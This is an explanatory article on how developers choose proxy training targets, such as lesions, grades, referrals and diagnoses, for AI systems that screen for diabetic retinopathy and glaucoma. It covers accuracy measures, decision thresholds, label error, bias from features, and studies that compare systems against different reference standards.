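# Choosing Proxy Training Targets for AI Systems in High-Stakes Screening

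## What a screening system is asked to predict

Screening means giving a quick, cheap test to a large group of people, most of whom have nothing wrong with them, to find the few who need a closer look. Photographing the eyes of people with diabetes is one example. Public agencies and firms similarly search many cases for a few positives when they choose which reports of child neglect to investigate, which benefit claims to check for fraud and which job applicants to interview. *Effect of the COVID‐19 pandemic on diabetic retinopathy and referral levels* (Scanlon, Norridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English diabetic eye screening programme graded photographs of 2,199,623 people in the year to March 2022. Of these people, 70.5% had no sign of disease in either eye, and 3.2% had referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to send the person for full examination.

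In screening, a machine-learning system takes in the data on a case (a photograph, a claim form, notes of a phone call) and returns a score. Whoever runs the programme sets a threshold. Cases that score above it get a closer look, and the rest wait for the next round. A lower threshold catches more of the positives but also calls in more healthy people, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the rule as "act if R(x) > t", where R(x) is the risk for a person with recorded characteristics x and t is the threshold.

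To define the risk, the developer has to choose a quantity for the model to predict, called the target. The developer then supplies past cases, each with a recorded value of the target, called the label. Possible targets are more varied than the word "disease" suggests.

### From the photograph to the benefit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Wales has diabetes. High blood sugar can damage the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most people with this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, notice nothing until a late stage. Public Health Wales' *Diabetic Eye Screening Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) describes how she is screened. She reads an eye chart, a member of staff puts drops in her eyes, and about 20 minutes later a photographer takes pictures of both retinas. A grader examines the pictures after she has gone home, and she then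 gets a letter that either invites her to another screening in a year or two or refers her to hospital.

The earliest thing a model could learn to predict is a lesion in the photograph, such as a small bleed, a fatty deposit or a tuft of new vessels. An expert labels each photograph by marking whether the lesion is there. These labels don't require waiting to see what happens to the patient, but they take skilled time on every picture. For *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026), a study from Seoul, three retina specialists each went through 6,904 photographs and marked every one yes or no for 12 findings and 3 diseases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) covers how to train a lesion detector with limited expert hours.

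A system can also be trained to predict a severity grade. British graders give each eye an R level, from R0 (no retinopathy) through R1 (mild) and R2 (moderate to severe) to R3 (new blood vessels growing), and an M level, where M1 means damage at the macula, the centre of the retina on which sharp vision depends. A grade gives more information than a yes or no. In Wales, 28.7% of the results in 2023–24 showed some retinopathy, 6.3% showed retinopathy that threatened sight and 0.8% showed the severe form. Grades are the easiest labels to obtain because the screening programmes already produce them, for more than two million people a year in England.

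The expert's decision to refer differs slightly from the grade, although the English rule makes M1, R2 and R3 referable and anything milder not. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, describe graders in north-east London who can see the patient's eyesight score and background as well as the pictures, and a further grader who confirms each referral. Poor pictures can also lead to referral. In Wales, 8.1% of results came from photographs too unclear to grade, and a second unclear set means a hospital referral whatever the state of the retina.

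Screening programmes can also refer people to more than one place. Scanlon and colleagues report 613,887 people at routine screening from January to March 2022. Of these, 15,431 went on to surveillance clinics, which take further photographs, 5,218 went to hospital on a routine referral and 1,279 went urgently. Another 15,678 were examined at a slit lamp, the microscope eye doctors use, which is where the programme sends people with poor photographs. Referral labels are as plentiful as grades, but they reflect how the local service is organised as well as the condition of the eye.

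If the woman goes to hospital, an ophthalmologist examines her and may add an OCT scan, which shows the retina in cross-section and measures its thickness. The resulting diagnosis can contradict the referral. The English *Diabetic eye screening audit schedule* suggests that services look for such disagreements among patients whom the hospital discharges after a first visit. The Ophthalmologist, a trade magazine, reports that OCT now prevents about 120,000 unnecessary hospital appointments a year. This round figure is best read as an order of magnitude, but it still suggests that a worrying photograph often doesn't mean a diseased eye. Diagnoses take weeks or months to arrive, and they exist mainly for people who were referred, so there is little data on those whom the graders sent home.

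The woman herself cares instead about whether she will go blind if nobody treats her. That outcome is slow and rare. According to *The contribution of the English NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2021), the programme screened 2.23 million people in 2017–18, while diabetic eye disease was the main cause of only 840 certifications of vision impairment in England in 2018–19, down from 1,334 nine years earlier. That is roughly one certification for every 2,700 people screened. Also, once doctors treat an eye, the record shows how it fared with treatment, not how the disease would have progressed without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that data contain the outcome of the action taken and never the outcome of the alternative. Developers can get closer to what she wants to know by predicting progression. A system called DeepDR Plus estimates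 from one photograph the risk that retinopathy will get worse within five years, though retinopathy can worsen without causing loss of sight.

Even a perfect forecast of untreated sight loss would leave out whether referral helps. Let Y(0) equal 1 if the woman would lose her sight without a referral and 0 if she would not, and let Y(1) be the same for the case in which she does get one. The benefit of referral for people with characteristics x is then

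E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x],

the average drop in the chance of sight loss. Any real person is either referred or not, so no record ever holds both numbers for her. Liu and colleagues give this its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can estimate the average for a group, either from a randomised trial or from ordinary records under strong assumptions, chiefly that the recorded characteristics capture everything that swayed the decision and also bears on the outcome. Public Health Wales, for instance, cites research from 1981 and 1985 on laser treatment for its statement that early identification and treatment can prevent loss of vision in 70–90% of people with sight-threatening retinopathy. The figure does not show which of them would have kept their sight anyway. And risk and benefit can come apart. Someone whose retina is past repair runs a very high risk and has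 little to gain from an appointment.

### Proxy targets and intermediate markers

A proxy target stands in for the quantity on which the decision depends. Guerdan and colleagues use Y* for the quantity that the human decision-makers have in mind, which the data do not contain, and Y for what the model predicts instead. Their examples include the cost of medical care in place of medical need, re-arrest in place of reoffending, and a supervisor's reviews in place of job performance.

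If the purpose of referral is to save sight, then the lesion, the grade, the referral decision, the diagnosis and the untreated risk are all proxies. But whether something is a proxy depends on the system's job. Rudnicka and colleagues consider a narrower job, in which software removes low-risk photographs from the queue so that human graders can spend their time on the others. For that job, the grade is close to the true target, because the software only has to predict what the graders would have said. The grade would not be as close to the target for a hospital that wanted to know whom to treat.

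An intermediate marker is a finding that lies between the raw data and the decision, such as a lesion or a measured thickness of the retina. Markers are one kind of proxy. A second expert can check a marker by looking at the same image, which isn't possible with other proxies, such as the future cost of a patient's care.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 50 of them have the disease. The system puts 90% of the ill above the threshold and 90% of the healthy below it.

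| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Below the threshold | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the system flags, here 45 out of 50. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, here 855 out of 950. Both are 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, which is 45 out of 140, or 32%. About two in three flagged people are healthy, because the healthy outnumber the ill by 19 to 1 and the system wrongly flags a tenth of them, or 95 people. The predictive value therefore depends on how common the disease is. At the same sensitivity and specificity, it falls to about 23% where 3.2% of people are ill, as with referable disease in England, and rises to about 74% where 23.8% are ill, the share in an American trial described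 below.

Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on the photographs from 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and positive predictive value from 17% to 47%. The most sensitive system, from NEC, also flagged 69.5% of the visits without referable disease. MONA's system flagged only 13.5% of those visits and caught 84.2% of the referable ones. Which system is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary appointment, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

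A fourth measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. If each of the 50 ill people is paired with each of the 950 healthy ones, the AUC is the share of those 47,500 pairs in which the ill person has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC describes the whole ranking, it can obscure how well the system performs at the threshold the programme has to use. The table above, for example, is consistent with any AUC from 0.81 to 0.99, depending on how the scores are distributed within each group. The review *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* (2025) reports that one team's newer system improved on its older one in both AUC (from 0.937 to 0.980) and specificity (from 59.4% to 87%), with no loss of sensitivity.

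All four measures depend on who is counted as having the disease, so changing that definition changes the score even when the software stays the same. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) compared one system's output with an ophthalmologist's grading for 1,051 patients. The system's sensitivity was 59.5% for any retinopathy and 100% for referable retinopathy, although the second figure is based on only 25 cases and the true value could be as low as 86%.

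### Target, reference standard, endpoint

Claims that a system "detects retinopathy" tend to conflate three choices. The target is what the model learned to predict. The reference standard is the set of labels that evaluators treat as correct when they test the model. The endpoint is the result that determines whether a trial succeeds.

The trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise its first autonomous diagnostic AI shows how easily agreement with experts can be mistaken for benefit to patients. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. They compared the system's results with those of experts at a Wisconsin reading centre, who graded wide-field stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same people. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the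 thresholds of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The trial was not designed to measure whether screening preserved anyone's sight. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, also judged a system against expert review at a reading centre, in three studies with over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

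Reference standards differ in how closely they are tied to what later happens to the patient. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) used two for one product. One was an ordinary reading-centre grade, and the other, which the paper calls prognostic, used severity scales that earlier research had linked to later loss of vision. The prognostic standard is stronger, but it is still a grade of images taken at the time, and its link to vision loss comes from other patients. In London the standard was the screening programme's own final human grade. Rudnicka and colleagues point out that this favours the human when the software is compared with the first human grader, because a second person checks only 10% of the photographs in which the first grader finds nothing. For the rest, the first grader's opinion is the reference standard.

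An endpoint can also measure what patients do, such as whether they complete their screening. In ACCESS, a randomised trial cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, the reported result was the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening, which reached 100% when an autonomous system was available. A developer could consistently train on lesions, test against grades and run a trial on attendance, as long as nobody treats success at one as success at the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (2026), a systematic review, warns that good diagnostic performance does not guarantee that a system is useful in the clinic.

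It may be best to train a screening system on one of these quantities and judge it on another. A developer may have good reason to train on grades, because millions of them exist, while no patient's record contains the benefit of referral. How well a model's agreement with graders predicts the sight a programme will save is still an open question.

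## When a proxy gives the right decision and when it does not

A proxy target is good enough for screening if it leads to the same referrals as the true target would. This depends largely on which cases the proxy gets wrong, so a proxy that is often wrong can still be good enough, and one that is nearly always right can be inadequate.

### The threshold for referral

Suppose that referring an ill person does an amount of good B, and that referring a healthy person does an amount of harm C through the wasted appointment, the worry and any needless tests. If a person's risk of being ill is p, referral brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The programme should therefore refer when

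pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 1/10, and anyone with a risk above 10% should get a referral. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) derive the same rule for treatment in *Decision curve analysis revisited* and note that the ratio of harm to good is usually subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. The rule also assumes that every ill person gains equally from referral, which is rarely true when a disease has grades of severity.

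The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. With this threshold, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8/0.2 = 4.

This exchange rate can put a value on a whole set of referrals, called the net benefit. With a threshold t, n people screened, TP correct referrals and FP unnecessary ones, it is

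TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* notes that at a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the system referred 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones. Its net benefit is 45 − 95/9, or about 34 per 1,000, which is as good as finding 34 ill people with no false alarms. Referring everybody would have a net benefit of 50 − 950/9, or about −56 per 1,000, which is worse than referring nobody.

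Developers also often choose the threshold by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a model whose predicted risks are accurate, this puts the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. If 3.2% of people have referable disease, as in England, developers who use this method are implicitly deciding that one correct referral is worth 30 unnecessary ones. Rousson and Zumbrunn applied the method to 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, and got a threshold of 0.306. For clinicians whose own threshold was much different, the resulting test was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

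### Constant label error

Now let Y be 1 if a person is ill and 0 if not, and let Z be the proxy label. (Guerdan and colleagues write Y* and Y for the same two things.) Suppose that the proxy marks a share a of ill people as positive and a smaller share b of healthy people:

P(Z = 1 | Y = 1) = a and P(Z = 1 | Y = 0) = b.

The label error is constant if a and b are the same for every kind of case. A model with enough data learns the probability of a positive label for people with characteristics x. Some of those positive labels belong to ill people and some to healthy people whom the proxy has marked wrongly, so

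P(Z = 1 | x) = a·P(Y = 1 | x) + b·(1 − P(Y = 1 | x)) = b + (a − b)·P(Y = 1 | x).

The score rises linearly with the true risk, so a higher risk always gives a higher score. The ranking therefore stays the same, and only the threshold changes. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a true risk of 10% becomes a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes the threshold shift as well known and draws the conclusion about ranking from it.

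Failing to move the threshold can cause serious errors. In this example, even a person with no risk scores 0.10, so a programme that kept its threshold just below 0.10 would refer everyone. If the proxy instead misses half of the ill and never gives a false alarm (a = 0.5, b = 0), the right threshold is 0.05, and a programme that stays at 0.10 refers too few people, only those whose true risk is above 20%. A programme that fills a fixed number of appointments from the top of the list doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking.

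*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) measured how proxy errors affect accuracy on simulated data, where everyone's true state was known. With 60,000 cases, a model trained on the true state was right 77% of the time. A model trained on a proxy with error rates of 20% in both directions was right 75% of the time, but accuracy fell to 51% when the proxy missed 40% of the positives and gave no false alarms. A threshold of one half shifts only when the two error rates are unequal. Screening thresholds are usually far below one half, where even equal error rates shift them. For example, with error rates of 10% in both directions, a 10% threshold on the true state becomes an 18% threshold on the proxy.

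If a and b are known, the true risk is (score − b)/(a − b), but finding them is difficult. Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating a as the share of positive labels among people who certainly have the disease, and b as the share among people who certainly don't. If only one of these is known, the other can be calculated from the prevalence of the disease and the overall share of positive labels. For example, if b is 0.1, 5% of people are ill and 14% of all labels are positive, then a must be 0.9.

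Correcting with poor estimates of a and b can be worse than not correcting at all. In the same simulation, correcting with the true error rates gave 73% to 75% accuracy, while correcting with estimated rates gave 65% to 69%. When both error rates were 20%, the uncorrected model did better than the one corrected with estimates.

### Differential label error

Suppose next that the proxy is a recorded diagnosis and that a second group of people sees a doctor less often. Only half of the ill people in this group have a recorded diagnosis, so a = 0.5, while b is still 0.1. The score for its members is 0.1 + 0.4 × risk.

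| True risk | Score in the first group (a = 0.9) | Score in the second group (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

A score of 0.18 means a true risk of 10% in the first group and 20% in the second, so people in the second group need twice the risk to get a referral. If 1,000 people from each group all have a risk of 15%, about 150 in each thousand are ill, but the system refers all 1,000 from the first group and nobody from the second.

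Testing the model against more labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the scores predict the labels correctly in both groups. Setting a separate threshold of 0.14 for the second group would solve it, but someone would first have to find out that a is lower there. Differences of this size occur in practice. When Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed data from an American care programme that used medical cost as a proxy for medical need, they found a false positive rate of 64% among enrolled patients and 37% among those not enrolled.

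The harm also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If nothing in the data revealed group membership, and the groups were equal in size and in risk, the model would learn the average line, 0.1 + 0.6 × risk, for everyone, and the error would in effect be constant again. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that fit this reasoning. ("Proxies" here means features that reveal group membership, not proxy labels.) Unfairness between groups rose more steeply with label bias where the features revealed group membership. In two datasets where they revealed little about it, even the highest level of label bias had no significant effect. Removing the revealing features can reduce the harm.

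*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding features can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the true outcome. This goes against the common advice to give a model every available feature. The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little effect on how much crime people commit, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record. That person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore raise that person's risk score when given the district, although it should lower it.

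For models in which the feature enters linearly, they derive a rule. A feature W should be left out if, among cases that are alike in the other features X,

sign Cov(Y, W | X) = −sign Cov(Z, W | X),

which means that higher values of W go with more of the true outcome and less of the proxy, or the reverse. A developer can compute the right-hand side from the data. The left-hand side usually takes an assumption, because nobody has recorded Y. For 25,918 felony arrests in one American county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the later offences, and leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. The evidence is firmer in a synthetic copy of health records that included both cost and later illness. There, a model trained on cost with 128 predictors found more high-need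 patients than one with 150, whatever the number of places in the programme. They also prove that if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, more information does not hurt.

Some differential error leaves the ranking intact. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order survives a broad range of errors that vary from case to case. Suppose graders overlook disease mostly in eyes with few signs of it, and these eyes are also at the lowest risk. Then *a* rises with the risk, and so does the score. Errors are dangerous when they depend on something unrelated to the risk, such as how often a person sees a doctor.

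### Few true outcomes or many proxy labels

So far we have assumed an unlimited supply of labels. Developers often have very few records of the true outcome, and a model may then learn more from a proxy, even a biased one.

At the English rate of roughly one certification of vision impairment for every 2,700 people screened, a programme with records on 100,000 people would have about 37 certifications. If half of the people had a characteristic that raised the risk of sight loss by 50%, there would be about 22 certifications in that half and 15 in the other. Chance alone typically produces differences of about 6, so a model could learn very little from a difference of 7. About 3,200 of the same people would have referable disease. Even if the characteristic raised the chance of referable disease by only 20%, the two counts would be about 1,745 and 1,455, a difference roughly five times what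 chance typically produces.

The proxy gives a clear answer of 20%, but the true figure is 50%. More records would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50%. Statisticians use "bias" for error that remains however much data there is, and "variance" for error that comes from the luck of a limited sample. A model trained on scarce true outcomes has little bias but high variance, while one trained on plentiful proxy labels has more bias but low variance.

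Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, works out this trade for linear models with d features. Training on n records of the true outcome, with noise of standard deviation σ, gives a worst-case expected error in the model's coefficients of at least

d × √(2σ²/(πn)).

Training on the proxy gives a worst-case error of at least half the total difference between the proxy's coefficients and the true ones, however many proxy labels there are. Having four times as many true outcomes halves the worst-case error of training on those outcomes but does not change this minimum. A proxy is therefore most attractive when true outcomes are few and noisy, when the model has many features to weigh, and when the features affect the proxy and the true outcome in much the same way.

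A developer can also use both the proxy and the true outcome. Bastani tested this on hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, which are far from medicine but for which both outcomes were recorded. The true outcome was a booking and the proxy was a click, which is roughly ten times as frequent. With over 2.2 million search results, Bastani could fit accurate models of both and compare them. Nearly all of the 15 features affected clicks and bookings similarly. The exception was price, which deterred bookings much more than clicks, so a model trained on clicks alone would tend to recommend hotels that are too expensive.

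Bastani then drew random samples of 10,000 results, in which bookings were scarce. The best method first fitted a model to the clicks and then used the bookings only to learn corrections to it, with a penalty that kept most of the corrections at or near zero. The next-best method trained on both outcomes at once, with extra weight on bookings. Averaged over 100 samples, the best method closed half the gap between the next-best method and a model trained on the bookings in the full dataset. In about 70% of the samples, it identified price as a source of bias.

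The method works best when the bias is confined to a few features. In simulations of this case, with 1,000 proxy records, 150 true ones and 100 features, it performed almost as well as a model given the exact bias. When the bias affected all 100 features, it performed only slightly better than the weighted method.

These results are a good reason to collect some true outcomes, even when there will be too few to train on. They can be used to correct a model trained on the proxy, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a small set of them to check which features to leave out. They can also reveal quirks in the records. In a second test, Bastani predicted diabetes at one healthcare provider with the help of a proxy, which was the same outcome among patients at two larger providers. The corrections often involved the code for obesity, which appeared for 5.6% of patients at the larger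 providers and 0.9% at the smaller one, although the patients' recorded body mass index did not differ significantly.

### Selecting the highest scores

Many programmes can take only the few cases with the highest scores, and for those cases the proxy tends to overstate the target. If the proxy and target are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, and each is standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cases with a proxy value of z average 0.7z on the target. Cases with a proxy value of 2 therefore average only 1.4 on the target, because some of what raised their proxy values was unrelated to the target.

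The shortfall grows as selection becomes stricter, from 0.3 at one standard deviation to 0.6 at two and 0.9 at three. Only about a third of the cases more than two standard deviations above the mean on the proxy are also that far above the mean on the target.

Selecting on the proxy can still be sensible. In this example, the average target value keeps rising with the proxy, so the people with the highest scores are still the best ones to select. But a programme that treated proxy scores as target values would expect far more severe disease than its clinics would find. If the average target value stopped rising at the highest proxy scores, which joint normality rules out, stricter selection in that range would gain nothing.

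Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting by a score can cause this even if everyone behaves as before. People who learn how the score works and adjust to it can further weaken the link between the score and what it is meant to measure.

### A framework for proxy labels

The errors described by a and b are only one way a label can mislead. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, sets out a framework for all of them. The first step is to determine whether the decision the model informs also affects the outcome in the records. A referral can affect sight loss because it may lead to treatment, but the decision doesn't affect the outcome when the model estimates what is in a meal or when an expert grades a photograph.

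They distinguish five sources of bias. The first, outcome measurement error, is the gap between Y and Z, and it can arise whether or not the decision affects the outcome. It includes both constant and differential label error. The other four arise only when the decision does affect the outcome:

- Intervention effects: the decision changes what happens, as with the treated eyes described earlier.
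- Selective labels: the outcome is on record only after one of the possible decisions. A child welfare agency, for instance, sees placements in foster care only among the cases it chose to investigate.
- Selection bias: earlier decision-makers chose some kinds of people more often than others, so the cases with labels are not typical of those the model will meet.
- Confounding: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a detail that a social worker heard on the phone.

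Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. In the simulation described above, a model trained on the true outcomes, with no label error, was right only about 61% of the time because it ignored the effect of treatment.

The framework also divides model building into two steps. The measurement model is the assumption that connects the records to the true target, and the prediction model is what the computer learns from the data. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but this does not test the measurement model, because those cases have the same kind of label. A developer who trains on recorded diagnoses without stating a measurement model has still adopted one, in which a = 1 and b = 0.

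Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people work with AI systems and found that 66 of them treated the proxy as identical to the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes. Only one of the other six examined measurement error. There is therefore little experimental evidence on whether a human reviewer would notice that a system was predicting the wrong thing.

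They recommend several checks for testing a measurement model, none of them conclusive. One is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others. For example, a child welfare model trained on foster care placements should also help predict later referrals and hospital admissions. Another is to ask how large the label error would have to be to change the decision. With b = 0.1, a score of 0.18 means a risk of 10% if a is 0.9, 13% if a is 0.7 and 20% if a is 0.5, so a programme that can't tell which value of a is right doesn't know how high the risk is for the people it refers.

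They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. Such a model would still miss half of the ill people in the second group above.

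## Training on experts' referral decisions

A model that predicted referral decisions perfectly would refer exactly the people the experts would have referred, including those referred by mistake. Whether that is good enough depends on who the experts were, what they could see and what instructions they had.

Developers can take referral labels from a programme's past decisions, or pay experts to review old cases and say which ones they would refer. Past decisions cost little to collect, and the people who made them often had the patient's notes as well as the images. But a clinic with a long waiting list may refer only its worst cases, and a model trained on its records would keep doing so after the clinic had hired more staff. Expert review costs more, but the developer chooses the experts and the information they see, and gets a label for every case, including those of people the programme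 sent home.

### Making the labels for Google's glaucoma system

Google researchers used the second approach for a glaucoma system in 2018. Glaucoma slowly destroys the optic nerve, usually without symptoms until a late stage, and the sight loss is permanent. Experts look for it in photographs of the retina by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow in the middle, called the cup, surrounded by a rim of nerve tissue. As nerve fibres die, the cup grows and the rim thins, so experts estimate the cup-to-disc ratio, which is the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc.

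Phene, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists*, trained their system on 86,618 photographs, one per patient, from American screening programmes and research studies, three Indian eye hospitals and the UK Biobank research collection. They hired 43 graders (14 glaucoma specialists, 26 other ophthalmologists and 3 optometrists), all of whom first had to pass a test. One or two graders assessed each photograph, going through a checklist of features of the optic disc and then judging whether it looked worrying enough to justify a full examination. They were told to use "gut feel" about what the patient needed rather than work out the answer from the checklist. They answered on a four-point scale describing the tests a doctor would order if resources allowed, which should have kept local shortages out of the labels. The top two levels counted as referable. But the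 graders saw only one photograph of each patient and didn't know the patient's race or the true size of the disc, both of which affect how suspicious a large cup is.

A single grader makes mistakes, so Phene and colleagues had the 1,205 test photographs graded more carefully. Three glaucoma specialists graded each photograph separately. The same three then took turns grading it again, and could see the earlier grades and comments without names. After this second round, they agreed on every feature and on the referral decision for 594 photographs. For the rest, the median of the three second-round grades became the reference standard.

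As a check, the specialists continued discussing 100 photographs until they agreed completely. The median grade from the first round would have led to a different referral decision than the final agreed grade for 3 of these, and the median from the second round for 1. So there was little to gain from discussion beyond the second round. However, the same three people gave the early and final grades, so the check does not show that three other specialists would have agreed with them.

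The model was a deep neural network that learned to predict the referral assessment and the individual features together, directly from the pixels. A concept-based model would instead calculate the assessment from the features.

### What experts add to a written rule

Glaucoma is a good candidate for this kind of label because there are no agreed rules for spotting it in a photograph. *Lights and Shadows on Artificial Intelligence in Glaucoma* describes a Los Angeles County programme that treated a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.6 or more as referable. Phene and colleagues cite two research teams that used higher cut-offs alongside other signs, one above 0.7 and the other at least 0.8. An eye with a ratio of 0.7 and nothing else wrong would be referable in Los Angeles but not under either team's rule. A developer who asks experts for a decision does not have to choose between these rules.

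Experts can also consider things that nobody has written into a rule. Phene and colleagues estimated how much each feature counted towards referral. The figures below are odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of referral rise when a feature is present and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Specialist panel | Network | Graders of the training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-to-disc ratio of 0.7 or more | 582 | 348 | 44 |
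| Notch in the rim | 29 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Gap in the layer of nerve fibres | 11 | 13 | 2.3 |
| Bared vessel at the edge of the cup | 4.7 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Bleeding at the disc | 3.2 | 2.2 (not significant) | 0.27 |

The first figures are so large because nearly every eye with a ratio of 0.7 or more was referable. The same four features ranked highest for the panel and the network. The fourth is a small vessel that normally follows the rim but has become exposed, often because the rim beside it has thinned. Earlier labelling rules omitted it and specialists rarely record it separately, but it clearly influenced their decisions. It may have influenced them more than usual here because the graders had just ticked it on the checklist.

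Bleeding at the disc shows the weakness of relying on judgement. The panel was more likely to refer patients who had it, but the graders of the training photographs were less likely to. Phene and colleagues point out that many of the photographs came from diabetic screening and that graders marked any bleeding regardless of cause, so some of it was probably due to diabetes. A network trained on such labels may learn not to treat bleeding at the disc as a sign of glaucoma, which would be a mistake in people without diabetes.

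A referral decision also matches the action the programme has to take. The expert has already weighed a missed case against a wasted appointment, so nobody has to estimate B and C. But the model learns the expert's trade-off, and experts differ a great deal in how they make it.

### One network and three reference standards

Phene and colleagues tested the network on three sets of photographs, each with its own reference standard.

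| Photographs | How referable cases were defined | Share referable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,205 from much the same sources as the training data | Panels of three glaucoma specialists, from the photograph alone | 18.1% | 0.945 |
| 9,642 from a diabetic screening programme for veterans in Atlanta | Referral and diagnosis codes from eye doctors who had the medical record and three photographs per eye | 9.2% | 0.855 |
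| 346 from a glaucoma clinic in Delhi | A specialist's diagnosis after a full work-up, with a test of the field of vision and an OCT scan | 81.7% | 0.881 |

Phene and colleagues attribute the drop in AUC to differences in both the reference standards and the patient populations. The Atlanta patients were older, and over 95% of them were men. In Delhi, half of the patients were "suspects", who are hard to classify by any method, and even the healthy patients had come to a glaucoma clinic. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the network had only learned to predict how graders judge photographs.

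Similarity between the training labels and the reference standard also doesn't explain the order of the results by itself. The AUC was lowest in Atlanta, where the standard consists partly of real referral decisions, which are close to what the network had learned to predict, although the difference between Atlanta and Delhi is within the margin of error. The results do show that a figure of 0.945 against a panel doesn't indicate how well the network will perform elsewhere, and that a network trained only on opinions about photographs can still rank patients fairly well by a diagnosis that required several other tests.

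Even with the same patients throughout, a drop could mean either that the graders missed signs in the photograph or that the photograph didn't contain enough information for anyone to make the diagnosis. To tell these apart, a developer could train one network on referral opinions and another on diagnoses from full work-ups, using the same photographs, and test both against the work-ups. If the second network did no better, the photographs rather than the labels would be limiting performance.

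### What newer glaucoma studies add

An Indian study from 2024 comes close to separating the two. *From Algorithm to Care* (Udenia, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smartphone-camera system detected 94% of glaucoma cases at a specialist centre, while specialists who graded the same images detected 60%. If that is right, the photographs held a good deal of information that the specialists did not use, and their referral labels would have marked two in five cases as healthy. However, the patients had established glaucoma and the controls came from a general eye clinic, so the two groups may have been easier to tell apart than people at a screening would be.

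Senthil, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI*, also tested a smartphone system against full work-ups. Among 213 patients of a glaucoma clinic in South India, its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 94.1%. It caught 96% of advanced cases and 87% of early ones, though only 23 cases were early. Three-quarters of the patients had glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, and several of the researchers work for the companies that make the camera and the software. The paper also cites an earlier study at rural eye centres. Among patients sent on for a full examination, the software's results agreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 80.3% of cases, compared with 55.3% for general ophthalmologists who had graded the photographs remotely. The ophthalmologists had also made more false referrals.

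Results were weaker in ordinary clinics. *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening* (Jan, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on 414 people aged 50 or over who were visiting their family doctor in Australia. A third of them had no usable photograph. For the others, the system had an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 65.0% and a specificity of 94.6%.

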